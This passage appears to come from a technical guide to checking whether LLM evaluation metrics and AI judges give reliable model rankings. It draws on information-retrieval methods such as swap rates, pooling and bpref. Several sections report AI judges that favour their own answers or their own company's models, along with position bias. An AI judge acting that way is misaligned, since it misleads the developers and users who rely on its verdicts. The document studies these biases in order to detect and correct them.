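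Precision at 30 had about twice the error rate of average precision, probably because it uses less information. It ignores the order of the first 30 documents and everything below them, while average precision uses the position of every relevant document. In *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010), measures that include documents further down the list were generally steadier, and precision at ten did worst.

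Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but produces more ties, and a metric that gave every model the same score would never make an error. A tester should therefore report the share of ties alongside the error rate. Setting the threshold as a percentage of the higher score makes it easier to compare metrics with different scales.

All 21 versions covered the same 50 topics, so the experiment tested whether results hold when the wording changes, but not when the subject does. A tester can do the same with chatbot prompts by asking several people to rewrite each one, then collecting and scoring new answers. If two models swap places when only the wording changes, their original scores were probably too close to rank them. A stable order is weaker evidence, because the models could still swap places on prompts about other subjects.

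### Splitting a prompt set in half

In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) used the swap method mentioned earlier to test whether comparisons between systems hold on new topics. The swap rate is how often two systems' order on one set of topics reverses on another set of the same size. They computed it for different numbers of topics and different gaps in average score. A standard collection of 50 topics yields two separate sets of at most 25, so they measured the rate directly up to that size and extrapolated beyond it. The rates were higher than they had expected.

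The same procedure works for a prompt set:

1. Score every candidate model on every prompt once. The remaining steps reuse these scores.
2. Split the prompts at random into two halves, keeping near-duplicates together.
3. For each pair of models, record the gap on the first half and whether the second half gives the opposite winner.
4. Repeat this for about 1,000 random splits.
5. Group the results by the size of the gap and compute the share of reversals in each group.
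6. Do it again with smaller sets, such as 50, 100 and 200 prompts, to see how quickly the rate falls.

The tester gets a table showing, for example, how often a two-point lead on 200 prompts reverses. If the leads in a group reverse more than, say, 5% of the time, they are too small to announce.

Models with similar win rates often swap ranks when the prompts change. In the earlier example, two candidates had true win rates of 52% and 50% against a baseline. The worse model would come out ahead on about 21% of 400-prompt sets. Two such sets would give different winners about a third of the time, since that happens whenever the worse model comes out ahead on exactly one of them. With 4,900 prompts in each set, the winners would differ only about 0.5% of the time.

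However, the thousand splits all reuse the same prompts, so they aren't new experiments. If the whole set happens to suit one model, that model will have an advantage in both halves.

*A few good topics* recounts how widely advice on the number of topics has varied. In 1976 Sparck Jones and van Rijsbergen wrote that fewer than 75 requests were of little use, 250 were usually acceptable and 1,000 were sometimes necessary. Buckley and Voorhees recommended at least 25 and preferably 50, and a 2008 study of statistical power arrived at 150. A large difference shows up on 25 topics, but a small one may not show up even on 250, so these numbers conflict less than they seem to. Swap rates from a tester's own models are a better guide than a general rule.

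The tester can also use split halves to test the whole ranking at once, by ranking all the models on each half and computing Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Webber and colleagues call this correlation predictivity. In their earlier work, average precision and nDCG had the highest predictivity, and precision at ten and reciprocal rank had the lowest.

Search researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent if Kendall's tau is at least 0.9, but rankings with a high overall correlation can still order the best systems very differently. Pal, Mitra and Kamps, in *Evaluation Effort, Reliability and Reusability in XML Retrieval*, describe an experiment that ranked systems again using far fewer relevance judgments. The new and old rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 across all systems and −0.03 among the ten best. Weak models also make rankings from two halves of a test set look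 stable, because they lose on both halves. Voorhees and Buckley left out the worst quarter of systems, a sensible precaution for language models too.

### How many prompts a reliable score needs

Exam designers have a similar problem, since a student's rank in the class should not depend on which questions were asked. Webber and colleagues note that test theory, the set of methods exam designers use, fits search experiments tolerably well if systems are treated as students and topics as questions. For language models, each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the prompt and an error. Only the error, which includes how much better a prompt suits one model than another, makes the ranking depend on the choice of prompts.

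Let V_models be the variance between the models' true averages and V_error the variance of the errors. With n prompts,

reliability = V_models / (V_models + V_error / n).

Suppose a reward model scores ten candidate models on 100 prompts. The tester takes each score, subtracts the candidate's average and the prompt's average, and adds back the overall average. The results have a variance of 2, which is V_error, so chance adds 2/100 = 0.02 to the variance of the candidates' averages. If those averages have a variance of 0.05, then V_models is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 and the reliability is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6.

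To reach a reliability of 0.9, the tester needs 2/n to be a ninth of 0.03, which means 600 prompts. In general, going from reliability R to a target R* multiplies the number of prompts by

R*(1 − R) / [R(1 − R*)].

The reliability is also the expected correlation between the models' scores on two separate prompt sets of that size. If the models' true averages and the errors are both normally distributed, you can use this correlation to calculate the share of model pairs whose order would differ between the two sets.

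| Reliability | Prompts needed in this example | Pairs that two such sets would order differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 30% |
| 0.7 | about 160 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 600 | 14% |
| 0.95 | about 1,270 | 10% |

Psychologists conventionally accept a reliability of 0.7. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the same threshold to a related measure of how precisely a judge's scores reveal the quality of individual answers. A reliability of 0.7 is low for a leaderboard, since a quarter of the pairs would change order on another prompt set.

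The formula assumes that errors on different prompts are independent. Suppose the tester reaches 600 prompts by writing ten variations on each of 60 requests. If errors on variations of the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the 600 prompts give only as much information as 600/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 160, independent ones. The reliability would then be about 0.7 instead of 0.9. Prompts from the same user, template or document cause the same problem. The tester can fix this by counting groups instead of prompts and keeping each group in one half when splitting the set.

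The formula also fails when the new prompts come from a different population. A model that is good at programming may be mediocre at medical advice, and more programming prompts won't reveal that. Suppose the models' strengths vary between subjects with a variance of 0.015, half of V_models. If the prompt set covers only two subjects, this adds 0.0075 to the error variance, and the reliability for other subjects can't exceed 0.03/0.0375 = 0.8. The tester can raise that limit by covering more subjects, but not by adding prompts on the same two.

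Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. If the ten candidates were twice as spread out, V_models would be four times as large, and the reliability with 100 prompts would be 0.86 instead of 0.6, with no improvement in the metric. A developer who wants to compare two checkpoints of one model therefore can't use a reliability measured on models from ten companies.

### More prompts or more comparisons

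A fixed number of AI judgments can cover more prompts or more comparisons per prompt. Gao and colleagues tested this trade-off with their 18 models. Comparing every pair of models in both orders on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts takes 153,000 judgments, while scoring each answer once takes 9,000. They limited the comparisons to 9,000 judgments and drew prompts and pairs at random 1,000 times. With more comparisons on each of fewer prompts, both the average correlation with Arena's ranking and the lower end of its confidence interval fell.

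The reason is easy to see if we divide the error in two. With n prompts and k comparisons on each, the error variance is roughly

V_prompt / n + V_comparison / (n × k).

A fixed budget determines n × k, so the second term stays the same however the tester divides the money. The first term shrinks only when n grows, so if prompts are free, the tester should make one comparison per prompt and use as many prompts as the budget allows.

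Prompts may be expensive if an expert has to write them. The best number of comparisons per prompt is then √[(V_comparison / V_prompt) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a comparison)]. If the two variances are equal and a prompt costs 25 times as much as a comparison, the best number is five.

Comparing every candidate with one fixed model also saves money. Gao and colleagues found that this worked about as well as comparing all the pairs for most strong judges. With GPT-4o as the judge, tau went from 0.80 to 0.83 on Arena-Hard's prompts and from 0.75 to 0.71 on AlpacaEval's.

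Similarly, in search evaluation, Pal and colleagues found that assessors did better to judge the top few results for many queries than to go far down the list for a few. But when assessors judged a random sample of the results, finishing fewer queries worked better than partly judging many. So the advice to spread judgments across many queries depends on choosing informative results to judge, such as those that systems ranked highest.

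### Changing the judge

None of these tests can detect a judge that favours one model on every prompt. Its bias appears in both halves of any split, and the reliability formula counts it as a real difference between models. To detect this bias, the tester has to change the judge. NIST's *Stability of Laboratory Tests* reports that changing the human assessors hardly affected the ranking of search systems.

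AI judges were less interchangeable. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five of them on 4,000 Arena votes from 2025, which covered nine models and 33 model pairs and included no ties. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflicted, Han and Kim recorded a tie. All the judging cost about $157. They had registered their hypotheses in advance. One was the common claim that judges disagree with people about single answers but still rank models in much the same order. For this to hold, the median kappa had to be below 0.6 and the median tau above 0.8.

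The median kappa was 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67, so the claim failed. The table also shows how often each judge found the correct, statistically significant winner in the 23 pairs of models that human votes could separate.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
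| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |

Nine models form 36 pairs. A tau of 0.89 means that the judge's ranking reverses two of them, 0.67 means six, and 0.17 means 15. The majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than either of the two best judges alone. Leaving out Luna, the worst judge, raised the median to 0.78, which still missed the threshold.

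The low kappas make the judges look worse than they are, because the human votes contain no ties and every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement. By a rough calculation from the kappas and tie rates, when the judges picked a winner, Flash-Lite agreed with the voter about 70% of the time and Luna about 54%. Luna is barely better than chance, while Flash-Lite would be at the noise ceiling if voters typically split 70 to 30.

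The taus are uncertain, partly because human votes couldn't separate ten of the 33 pairs, so some of the reversals may be errors in the human ranking. Han and Kim also simulated judges that made the same share of mistakes at random, and all five real taus fell within the range this produced. With only nine models, the ranking alone can't show whether a judge is biased or merely noisy. But a breakdown by company shows that the judges systematically favoured some companies' models, in several cases their own company's. For instance, Opus and Sonnet both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters put it seventh.

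### What a second judge adds

Someone without human votes can only check one AI judge against another. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheap judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, which come from different companies. They kept a conclusion only if two judges found the same significant winner. On average, 90% of these shared conclusions matched the result from human votes, compared with 80% of the conclusions from a single judge.

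| Judges | Correct conclusions | Share of the 23 pairs with a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna | 7 of 8 | 35% |
| Luna and Flash-Lite | 7 of 8 | 35% |

The whole improvement came from removing Luna's mistakes. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite didn't help because both were wrong about the same pair. Adding Luna to Haiku made the results worse, because it discarded 15 of Haiku's 22 correct conclusions and kept the one mistake, which all three judges shared.

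A second judge can therefore reveal a problem, but its agreement doesn't show that the first judge is right. If two judges agree on only eight of 23 pairs, at least one of them is probably unsuitable, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. A third judge could settle the question, but only if the judge in the minority is the bad one. Han and Kim recommend a small set of human labels instead. About 200 votes would probably have been enough to show that Luna was the worse judge, since the standard error of each kappa would be about 0.06 and Luna's kappa was 0.25 below Flash-Lite's. In this study, the judges with higher kappas also had equal or higher taus, but Gao and colleagues found that the two can diverge, so the ranking is worth checking too.

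Collecting more verdicts from a bad judge doesn't solve the problem either. Han and Kim took the 23 pairs in which the human win rate was at least ten points from 50%, drew samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts, and looked for the smallest size at which 95% of the samples matched the human winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 pairs. Individual human votes are noisier, and on eight pairs it took 50 or 100 of them to match the result of the full human vote.

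The other judges often failed to reach the human result at any sample size. This happened on six pairs for Sonnet, eight for Opus and 16 for Luna. On these pairs, the judge's win rate was either on the wrong side of 50% or too close to 50% to be conclusive. Luna was significantly wrong on seven of its 16 pairs and inconclusive on the other nine. More verdicts might settle some of the inconclusive pairs, but would only make the wrong results look more certain.

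A tester who uses several judges can add them to the reliability formula. Let V_judge be the variance in how differently judges rate the same model, after allowing for some judges being more lenient overall. With J judges and very many prompts, reliability approaches

V_models / (V_models + V_judge / J).

If V_judge is half of V_models, reliability can't exceed 0.67 with one judge but can reach 0.91 with five, provided the judges' biases are independent. A bias that all five share stays in V_models and makes the ranking look more reliable than it is.

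### What a single vote can't show

Han and Kim tested whether judges make the same mistakes. All three cheap judges picked a winner in 2,351 comparisons. In 15.8% of these, all three disagreed with the voter, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

This apparent evidence of shared bias may partly reflect disagreement among people, because each comparison had just one human vote. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer and three excellent judges all pick it. A random voter will disagree with all three 30% of the time, while the independence calculation predicts 0.3³, or 2.7%. The judges would seem to make the same mistake, even though the vote came from someone in the minority. Han and Kim suspect that such votes explain much of their result, because the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion when comparing whole models, where the noise averages out.

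The same difficulty affects an analysis that Arena published in September 2026, which Han and Kim also discuss. Twelve models judged the pairs of answers from 1,460 Arena votes, and even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. If people split 60 to 40 on each of those pairs, the judges did as well as anyone could. But if nine in ten people would have chosen the other answer in many of the pairs, the judges share a serious bias. Collecting five or more votes on each of a sample of these pairs would show which explanation is right.

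In Han and Kim's study, Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet ran with a little reasoning, so Luna's poor result may be due to that setting rather than the model. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing the results for Anthropic's three, for what they describe as a logistical reason.

The tests also used only one judging prompt. Opus and Sonnet agreed with voters less than Haiku did, although they are larger and much stronger models. This may be because they gave more weight to accuracy than to presentation, but nobody has tested that explanation on these data. Replacing Haiku with either model would have changed the ranking, so one capable model can't be assumed to stand in for another as a judge.

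### Judges that are consistent and wrong

A judge can give the same verdict every time it is asked and still be wrong, though developers sometimes cite this repeatability in a judge's defense. Han and Kim had their judges make 500 comparisons three times. Luna gave the same result all three times in 81% of them, close to Sonnet's 84.5%, even though half of Luna's conclusions about models were wrong.

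A judge can also be repeatable because of its temperature, a setting in many models that controls how randomly they choose each word. At zero, they nearly always give the same output for the same input. The two most repeatable judges, Flash-Lite (100%) and Haiku (94%), were the only ones that ran at zero. They also happened to agree best with people, but setting the temperature to zero wouldn't remove a judge's bias.

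Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a much wider gap between a model's consistency and its agreement with people. Nine people and two small open models scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points above the human scores on average.

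Disagreement among the people can't explain this, since their marks had an average correlation of 0.97. But both judges were small and old by 2026 standards, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019. The study shows that a judge can be very repeatable and still agree poorly with people, but not how often this happens with the models developers now use.

A harder test is to change something that shouldn't matter. Choi and colleagues add typos, line breaks or synonyms to a judge's instructions and check whether its scores still separate good answers from bad ones equally well. They compare the judge with people only after it passes. This order makes sense because a judge whose scores change with typos will agree with people partly by luck. However, a judge that always rewards longer answers would pass easily, because typos in the instructions don't change the length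 of the answers.

Instability can still help find errors when human labels are scarce. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) studied a panel of 17 AI judges whose majority verdict differed from the human label on 34% of Arena comparisons. Each verdict received a risk score that rises when the panel is undecided, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit the pattern of the others, or when changes such as swapping the answers affect the result. The panel's verdict differed from the human label on 19.5% of the half with the lowest scores.

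Some of that remainder is probably voter noise, as in Han and Kim's study. The rest are mistakes that the panel's judges make confidently and in agreement, so rechecking with the same judges won't uncover them. A tester who uses such scores to choose which verdicts people review should include the risky ones and a random sample of those that look safe.

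## Dealing with missing human judgments

People never judge every answer a metric has to score, so every human reference has gaps. Random gaps only make the results less precise, and more votes will fix that. Gaps that depend on which model wrote an answer, or on how hard two answers were to tell apart, can bias the results, and collecting more votes in the same way won't remove the bias. Search researchers met this problem early because TREC's assessors read only a pool of documents for each topic.

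### What a pool leaves out

Suppose assessors judged a pool containing the top 100 documents from each of ten systems, and somebody builds an eleventh system a year later. Its top ten contains six relevant documents, but two of them weren't in the pool, so nobody has judged them. The usual scoring rule treats unjudged documents as irrelevant, which gives the new system a precision at 10 of 0.4 instead of 0.6. The older systems don't lose points this way, because the assessors read everything in their top 100.

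*Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes how Justin Zobel measured this penalty in 1998. He took a system that had contributed to the pool, deleted the relevant documents that only it had found, and scored it again as if it had never taken part. Scores changed by 0.5% on average on one TREC collection and by 2.2% on another. Later researchers made the test stricter by deleting everything that only one research group had found, because systems from the same group retrieve much the same documents. The average change on the TREC-8 collection was still only 0.8%, which is no more than a change of assessors can cause.

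Zobel also found that the pools had missed many relevant documents. According to NIST, these were spread roughly evenly across systems, so finding them would have raised every system's score without changing the ranking much. Two collections that tested searching across languages did worse, with average changes of 6.3% and 8.0% under the stricter test, and Buckley and colleagues advise caution with both.

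The test can't detect a bias that all the contributing systems share, as a 2005 collection of about a million news articles showed. Fifty varied runs contributed to its pool, and NIST expected the pool to be good. One run, from the company Sabir Research, built each query from the 250 terms that occurred most often in documents already known to be relevant in an older collection. It scored only slightly above the median, but it was the only run to contribute 405 of the pool's relevant documents. Without them, its average precision would have fallen by almost a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202. Only one other run would have lost more than 8%.

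Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the size of the collection. Most systems rank documents that contain the topic's title words first, and a million articles include enough of these to fill the pool and crowd out relevant documents that use other words. If Sabir hadn't taken part, the leave-out test wouldn't have produced such an unusual result, and later systems that worked like Sabir's would have received scores that were too low.

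*Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* (Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues) calls pooling inherently biased against systems that didn't contribute to the pool, while NIST's summary of the 1990s studies says such systems weren't harmed. Both can be right, because the size of the bias depends on how much of the collection the pool covers and how varied the contributing systems are.

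### Scoring only what people have judged

Instead of treating unjudged documents as irrelevant, a measure can ignore them. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, introduced one called bpref, which depends only on how often a system ranks a document judged irrelevant above one judged relevant. For a topic with R relevant documents,

bpref = (1/R) × sum over the relevant documents found of (1 − N/R),

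where N is the number of judged irrelevant documents above that relevant one, counting only the first R of them in the list.

For example, a topic might have two known relevant documents, and a system might return five documents in this order: unjudged, relevant, irrelevant, unjudged, relevant. The relevant document in second place has no judged irrelevant document above it, so it contributes 1 to bpref. The one in fifth place has one above it, so it contributes 1 − 1/2. Bpref is the average of the two, 1.5/2 = 0.75. Average precision counts the unjudged documents as irrelevant and comes to (1/2 + 2/5)/2 = 0.45.

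| The two unjudged documents | Average precision | bpref |
|---|---|---|
| Still unjudged | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Both relevant | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Both irrelevant | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Average precision counted unjudged documents as irrelevant. bpref in effect treated them as similar to the judged ones, which worked well in one case and badly in the other.

Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref on real runs by deleting judgments at random from three TREC collections and measuring how much the ranking of systems changed. They used a variant of bpref that works better for topics with only one or two relevant documents. The variant's ranking kept a tau above 0.9 with the original until they had removed about half the judgments in the noisiest collection and about three quarters in TREC-8. Average precision was less stable. But random deletion creates the kind of gap that bpref handles best. Buckley and Voorhees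 warn that a good system of a new kind might retrieve more unjudged irrelevant documents, in which case bpref would score it too high.

Inferred measures estimate the score a system would get with complete judgments. The assessors label a random sample of the pool, and the tester uses the labelled documents to estimate how many of the others are relevant. If five of a system's top ten are in the sample and three of those are relevant, the inferred precision at 10 is 0.6. Because the sample is random, the tester can also calculate a margin of error. Buckley and colleagues describe a refined version by Javed Aslam and others, which samples more heavily where a label would improve the estimate most.

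A tester can bound a score without assuming anything about the missing labels by computing it twice, once with every unjudged document counted as irrelevant and once with every one counted as relevant. For example, a top ten with five relevant documents, three irrelevant and two unjudged has a precision between 0.5 and 0.7. If one system's lowest possible score is above another's highest, no further judging can reverse their order. If the ranges overlap, the tester can have the unjudged documents in those results judged next.

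### Gaps in preference data

Some metrics test candidate models on pairs of answers collected years ago. AlignEval, for example, scores models on how well they judge pairs that each include an answer from an early version of GPT-4. A new model's skill at spotting the mistakes GPT-4 made in 2023 is weak evidence about whether people will prefer its answers to those of a current rival. As models improve, they may also all score near the top on the old pairs, so the metric can no longer distinguish between them.

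Public votes also have gaps because some models receive far more votes than others. Arena says it shows its best models more often, which makes sense for visitors but leaves less data on weaker and newer models. A model with 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength has a rating uncertain by about 21 points either way, while 10,000 votes reduce this to about 7. Many pairs of models may have few direct votes or none. The Bradley–Terry formula fills those gaps with estimates, so a metric that seems to match people's preferences on such a pair is matching the formula's estimate. Agreement is therefore worth computing separately for pairs that voters compared directly.

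Testers often drop ties, which are not a random part of the data. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions what a draw means, since it might reflect the request more than the two models. If a metric is validated without tied pairs, its behavior on them in use is untested. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, people prefer model A on 35, prefer model B on 35 and call 30 a tie. A metric that matches all 70 decisive votes but always picks A's longer answer on the ties has 100% accuracy once the ties are dropped, yet it gives A a 65% win rate against an equal opponent.

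AI judges also leave gaps when they refuse to give a verdict or when software can't read their answer. Score bounds work well here. If a judge returns 460 verdicts on 500 prompts and the candidate wins 250 of them, the reported win rate is 54.3%. Counting all 40 missing verdicts as losses gives 50%, and counting them as wins gives 58%, so the candidate's lead over the baseline depends on the missing verdicts. Refusals probably cluster on medical, legal or other sensitive prompts, where one model may be much more cautious than the other. Having a person judge the 40 missing pairs is better than guessing and can be done in an afternoon.

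### Leaving out one model family

Zobel's test applies directly to preference data if a family of models from one company takes the place of a research group. The tester removes all human judgments that involve the family's answers, recomputes the metric, and checks how much the scores of the family's models change. If the metric uses stored pairs, the tester drops every pair containing one of the family's answers and scores its models on the rest. If it uses a reward model, the tester has to train a second copy without those judgments. An AI judge is harder to retrain, so the tester replaces any judge from the family with judges from other companies.

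Suppose a reward model gives a company's newest model a 54% win rate against other models, and a copy trained without votes on that company's models gives it 49%. Some of the drop may come from the smaller training set, so the tester should also train a copy that omits the same number of votes at random. If that copy gives 53%, about four points of the drop come from losing the votes on that company's models in particular. A new model with an equally unfamiliar style could be underrated by a similar amount, which is more than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard.

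Grouping models by family makes sense. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated bias from real differences in quality and found that some judges favour their own answers and those of related models. Defining a family by company may be too narrow, though. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges also favour related "student" models, a bias they consider harder to detect than other known ones. Developers often train new models on an older model's answers, so for this test a small open model from one company may belong in the same family as a judge from another.

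Like the original, this test is limited by the variety of models in the data. If all the families learned from similar material and write in a similar style, removing one changes little, because the remaining families are still much like it. A good result then shows only that the metric is fair to another model of the usual kind. The Sabir run suggests including a few models that work or write very differently, even if they aren't among the best.

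### Discarding the pairs that a judge finds hard

Some gaps are deliberate. In the experiment behind AlignEval, Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which GPT-4o gave the same verdict regardless of which answer came first. This filter removed 58.3% of the pairs on AlpacaEval's prompts and 50.7% on Arena-Hard's. It also greatly changed the main result, the correlation between how well 15 models judge answers and how well they write them.

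| Prompts | Pairs discarded | Correlation with all pairs | Correlation after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 58.3% | 0.743 | 0.839 |
| Arena-Hard | 50.7% | 0.793 | 0.971 |

Liu and colleagues think the filter removed noise. Some answers are too similar for anyone to have a firm preference, and on others GPT-4o was effectively guessing. A label based on a guess can't show which of the 15 models judges better, so removing it should raise the correlation.

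The size of the discarded share supports part of this explanation. If GPT-4o had chosen each verdict at random, its two verdicts would have conflicted only half the time. They conflicted 58.3% of the time, so it must often have chosen an answer because of its position, and such verdicts are worthless as labels. The filter also misses some guesses, because two random verdicts agree about half the time and are then kept.

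The less favourable reading is that the filter removed the hard cases. People may have had clear preferences on many of the discarded pairs, for reasons that GPT-4o missed. The rise in correlation can't rule this out, because both rankings in the experiment came from GPT-4o's verdicts, with no human votes. The ranking of models as writers did use every pair, but when the two verdicts on a pair conflict, the candidate gets one win and one loss, whichever model it is. Most of the information in that ranking therefore came from the pairs that survived the filter, so a high correlation between the two rankings is partly to be expected.

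Position bias makes the noise reading more likely for many of the discarded pairs, but it doesn't settle what people would have said about them. A small experiment could settle this by collecting five human votes on each of 100 discarded pairs. If people have no preference, at least four of the five voters will agree on about 38% of the pairs by chance. If people typically split 80 to 20, at least four will agree on about 74%. The difference is large enough to show which reading is closer to the truth.

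Filtering doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark from HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, and kept only pairs where annotators had marked one answer as much better. Models' scores on it correlated with Arena's ranking at 0.813, lower than their scores on either version of AlignEval, perhaps because the prompts were less carefully chosen.

The danger is greater when a developer reports how often a metric agrees with people. If a judge is right on 90% of the pairs where it is consistent and 50% of the others, and the developer discards 58.3% of pairs as inconsistent, the published accuracy is 90%, but accuracy on all pairs would be 67%. In use, the metric will also have to score pairs like those discarded. A tester should ask for the share of pairs discarded, the rule used to discard them, and the agreement on all pairs, with conflicting verdicts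 counted as ties.

### Filling the gaps with an AI judge

The cheapest way to replace a missing human label is to have an AI judge supply one, but search researchers disagree about whether this is acceptable. Supporters point to the low cost and to evidence from system rankings. At TREC in 2024, Shivani Upadhyay, Jimmy Lin and colleagues ranked 77 runs from 19 teams using a language model's relevance labels and again using human assessors' labels, and the two rankings correlated highly. Having people correct or filter the model's labels did not noticeably improve the match. If AI labels give nearly the same order of systems, a field with little money could use them to build much larger collections and to judge new documents as soon as a new system retrieves them.

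Ian Soboroff of NIST argued against the practice in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. The judgments define a perfect score, so a system that ranks documents with the same language model that made them will look perfect. A system that is better than the model will lose points wherever it is right and the model is wrong. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz add that participants can exploit an AI judge by building it into their own systems.

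Buckley and Voorhees noted in 2004 that methods for avoiding human relevance judgments rated good systems much too low. Those methods were far cruder than a modern AI judge, however.

The two sides mostly disagree about what the labels are for. A high correlation across 77 runs is enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but not to rank the best, where a new system is most likely to differ from the judge. The objection probably matters more for language models, because developers often train one model on another's preferences, and a candidate can learn the judge's preferences this way even if nobody intends it.

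The way a product uses a model can also make the evaluation circular. Suppose a developer's product writes eight answers to each request and uses GPT-4o to pick the one it shows. If GPT-4o also supplies the missing labels, the product will get a better score than people would give it, because GPT-4o has already picked each answer as the best of eight.

AI judges also tend to favour their own answers. Arena reported on 30 September 2026 that they prefer them 70% more often than people do. The increase is relative, so if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model itself would choose them 68% of the time. Some of that gap may come from a taste that AI judges share. If other AI judges chose the same answers 60% of the time, 20 of the 28 points would reflect that shared taste, and eight would be specific to the model's own answers. The shared taste still causes errors in predicting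 human votes, and using another company's judge wouldn't remove it.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies another reason a judge may seem to favour its own answers. A judge that got a question wrong will often fail to recognise the right answer, so it may choose its own wrong answer over another model's right one, even though it might have chosen any model's wrong answer. Against a baseline that allows for this, only 51% of the self-preference findings remained statistically significant. Because a real effect remains in about half the cases, a tester should still avoid using a judge to fill in missing human judgments in comparisons that involve its own model family.

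### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A tester who has some human labels can estimate how wrong the judge is and adjust for it. Let θ be the share of prompts on which people prefer the candidate to a baseline, and p the share on which the judge does. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the chance that it picks the candidate when people do. Its specificity, q₀, is the chance that it picks the baseline when people do. The judge's verdicts for the candidate include correct ones and mistaken ones, so

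p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.65, and it reports a 60% win rate for the candidate. The corrected win rate is (0.60 + 0.65 − 1)/(0.65 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.25/0.50, or 50%. We can check this with 100 prompts, where people prefer the candidate on 50 and the baseline on the other 50. On average, the judge picks the candidate on 42.5 of the first 50 and 17.5 of the other 50, for a total of 60, so the candidate's whole lead comes from the judge's errors.

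The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for imperfect medical tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges. They add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's two accuracy rates. With n AI verdicts, and human labels on m₁ prompts that the candidate won and m₀ that it lost, the variance of the corrected win rate is about

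[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

The correction can leave a wide margin of error. With 800 AI verdicts and 100 human labels of each kind, the example's corrected win rate of 50% has a margin of about 13.5 points, whereas the raw 60% would have seemed accurate to within 3.4 points. If the 200 human labels came from a random sample of the same prompts, the tester could ignore the judge and get a margin of about seven points from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is accurate enough to be worth using, and they reduce the margin by starting with a small pilot and then collecting more labels of the kind that contributes most to the error.

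The correction also can't fix a wrong ranking if the tester uses the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, because it then rescales and shifts all the win rates equally and leaves their order unchanged. A judge that favours long answers has a higher sensitivity and a lower specificity for a wordy model than for a terse one. To remove the wordy model's advantage, the tester needs separate rates, and therefore separate human labels, for each model or at least each model family.

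Disagreement among people also makes correction harder. Lee and colleagues assume that each item has one settled human label, but testers often have only one vote per pair. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every prompt and a perfect judge always picks the majority's choice. If each model is the majority's choice on half the prompts, the judge's sensitivity and specificity against single votes are both 0.70. Suppose most people then prefer a better candidate on 70% of prompts. It wins 58% of individual votes and 70% of the judge's verdicts, but correcting the judge's figure with the old rates gives an estimated human win rate of (0.70 + 0.70 − 1)/0.40, or 100%. Combining several votes into each label reduces this error, and collecting new labels on the new candidate avoids it.

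Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to sharpen them. The judge scores all the prompts, people label a random sample, and the estimate is

human win rate on the sample + λ × (judge's win rate on all prompts − judge's win rate on the sample).

If people prefer the candidate on 52% of the sample, and the judge prefers it on 61% of the sample but only 60% of all prompts, the sample was slightly too favourable to the candidate. With λ at 0.4, the estimate is 52 − 0.4 × 1 = 51.6%. The judge's general leniency cancels out because it affects both of its win rates. λ controls how much weight the judge gets, and the best value is lower for a judge that agrees less with people. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applies this approach to comparing models and reports tighter estimates that remain unbiased. (Arena's AutoEval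 scores are unrelated.)

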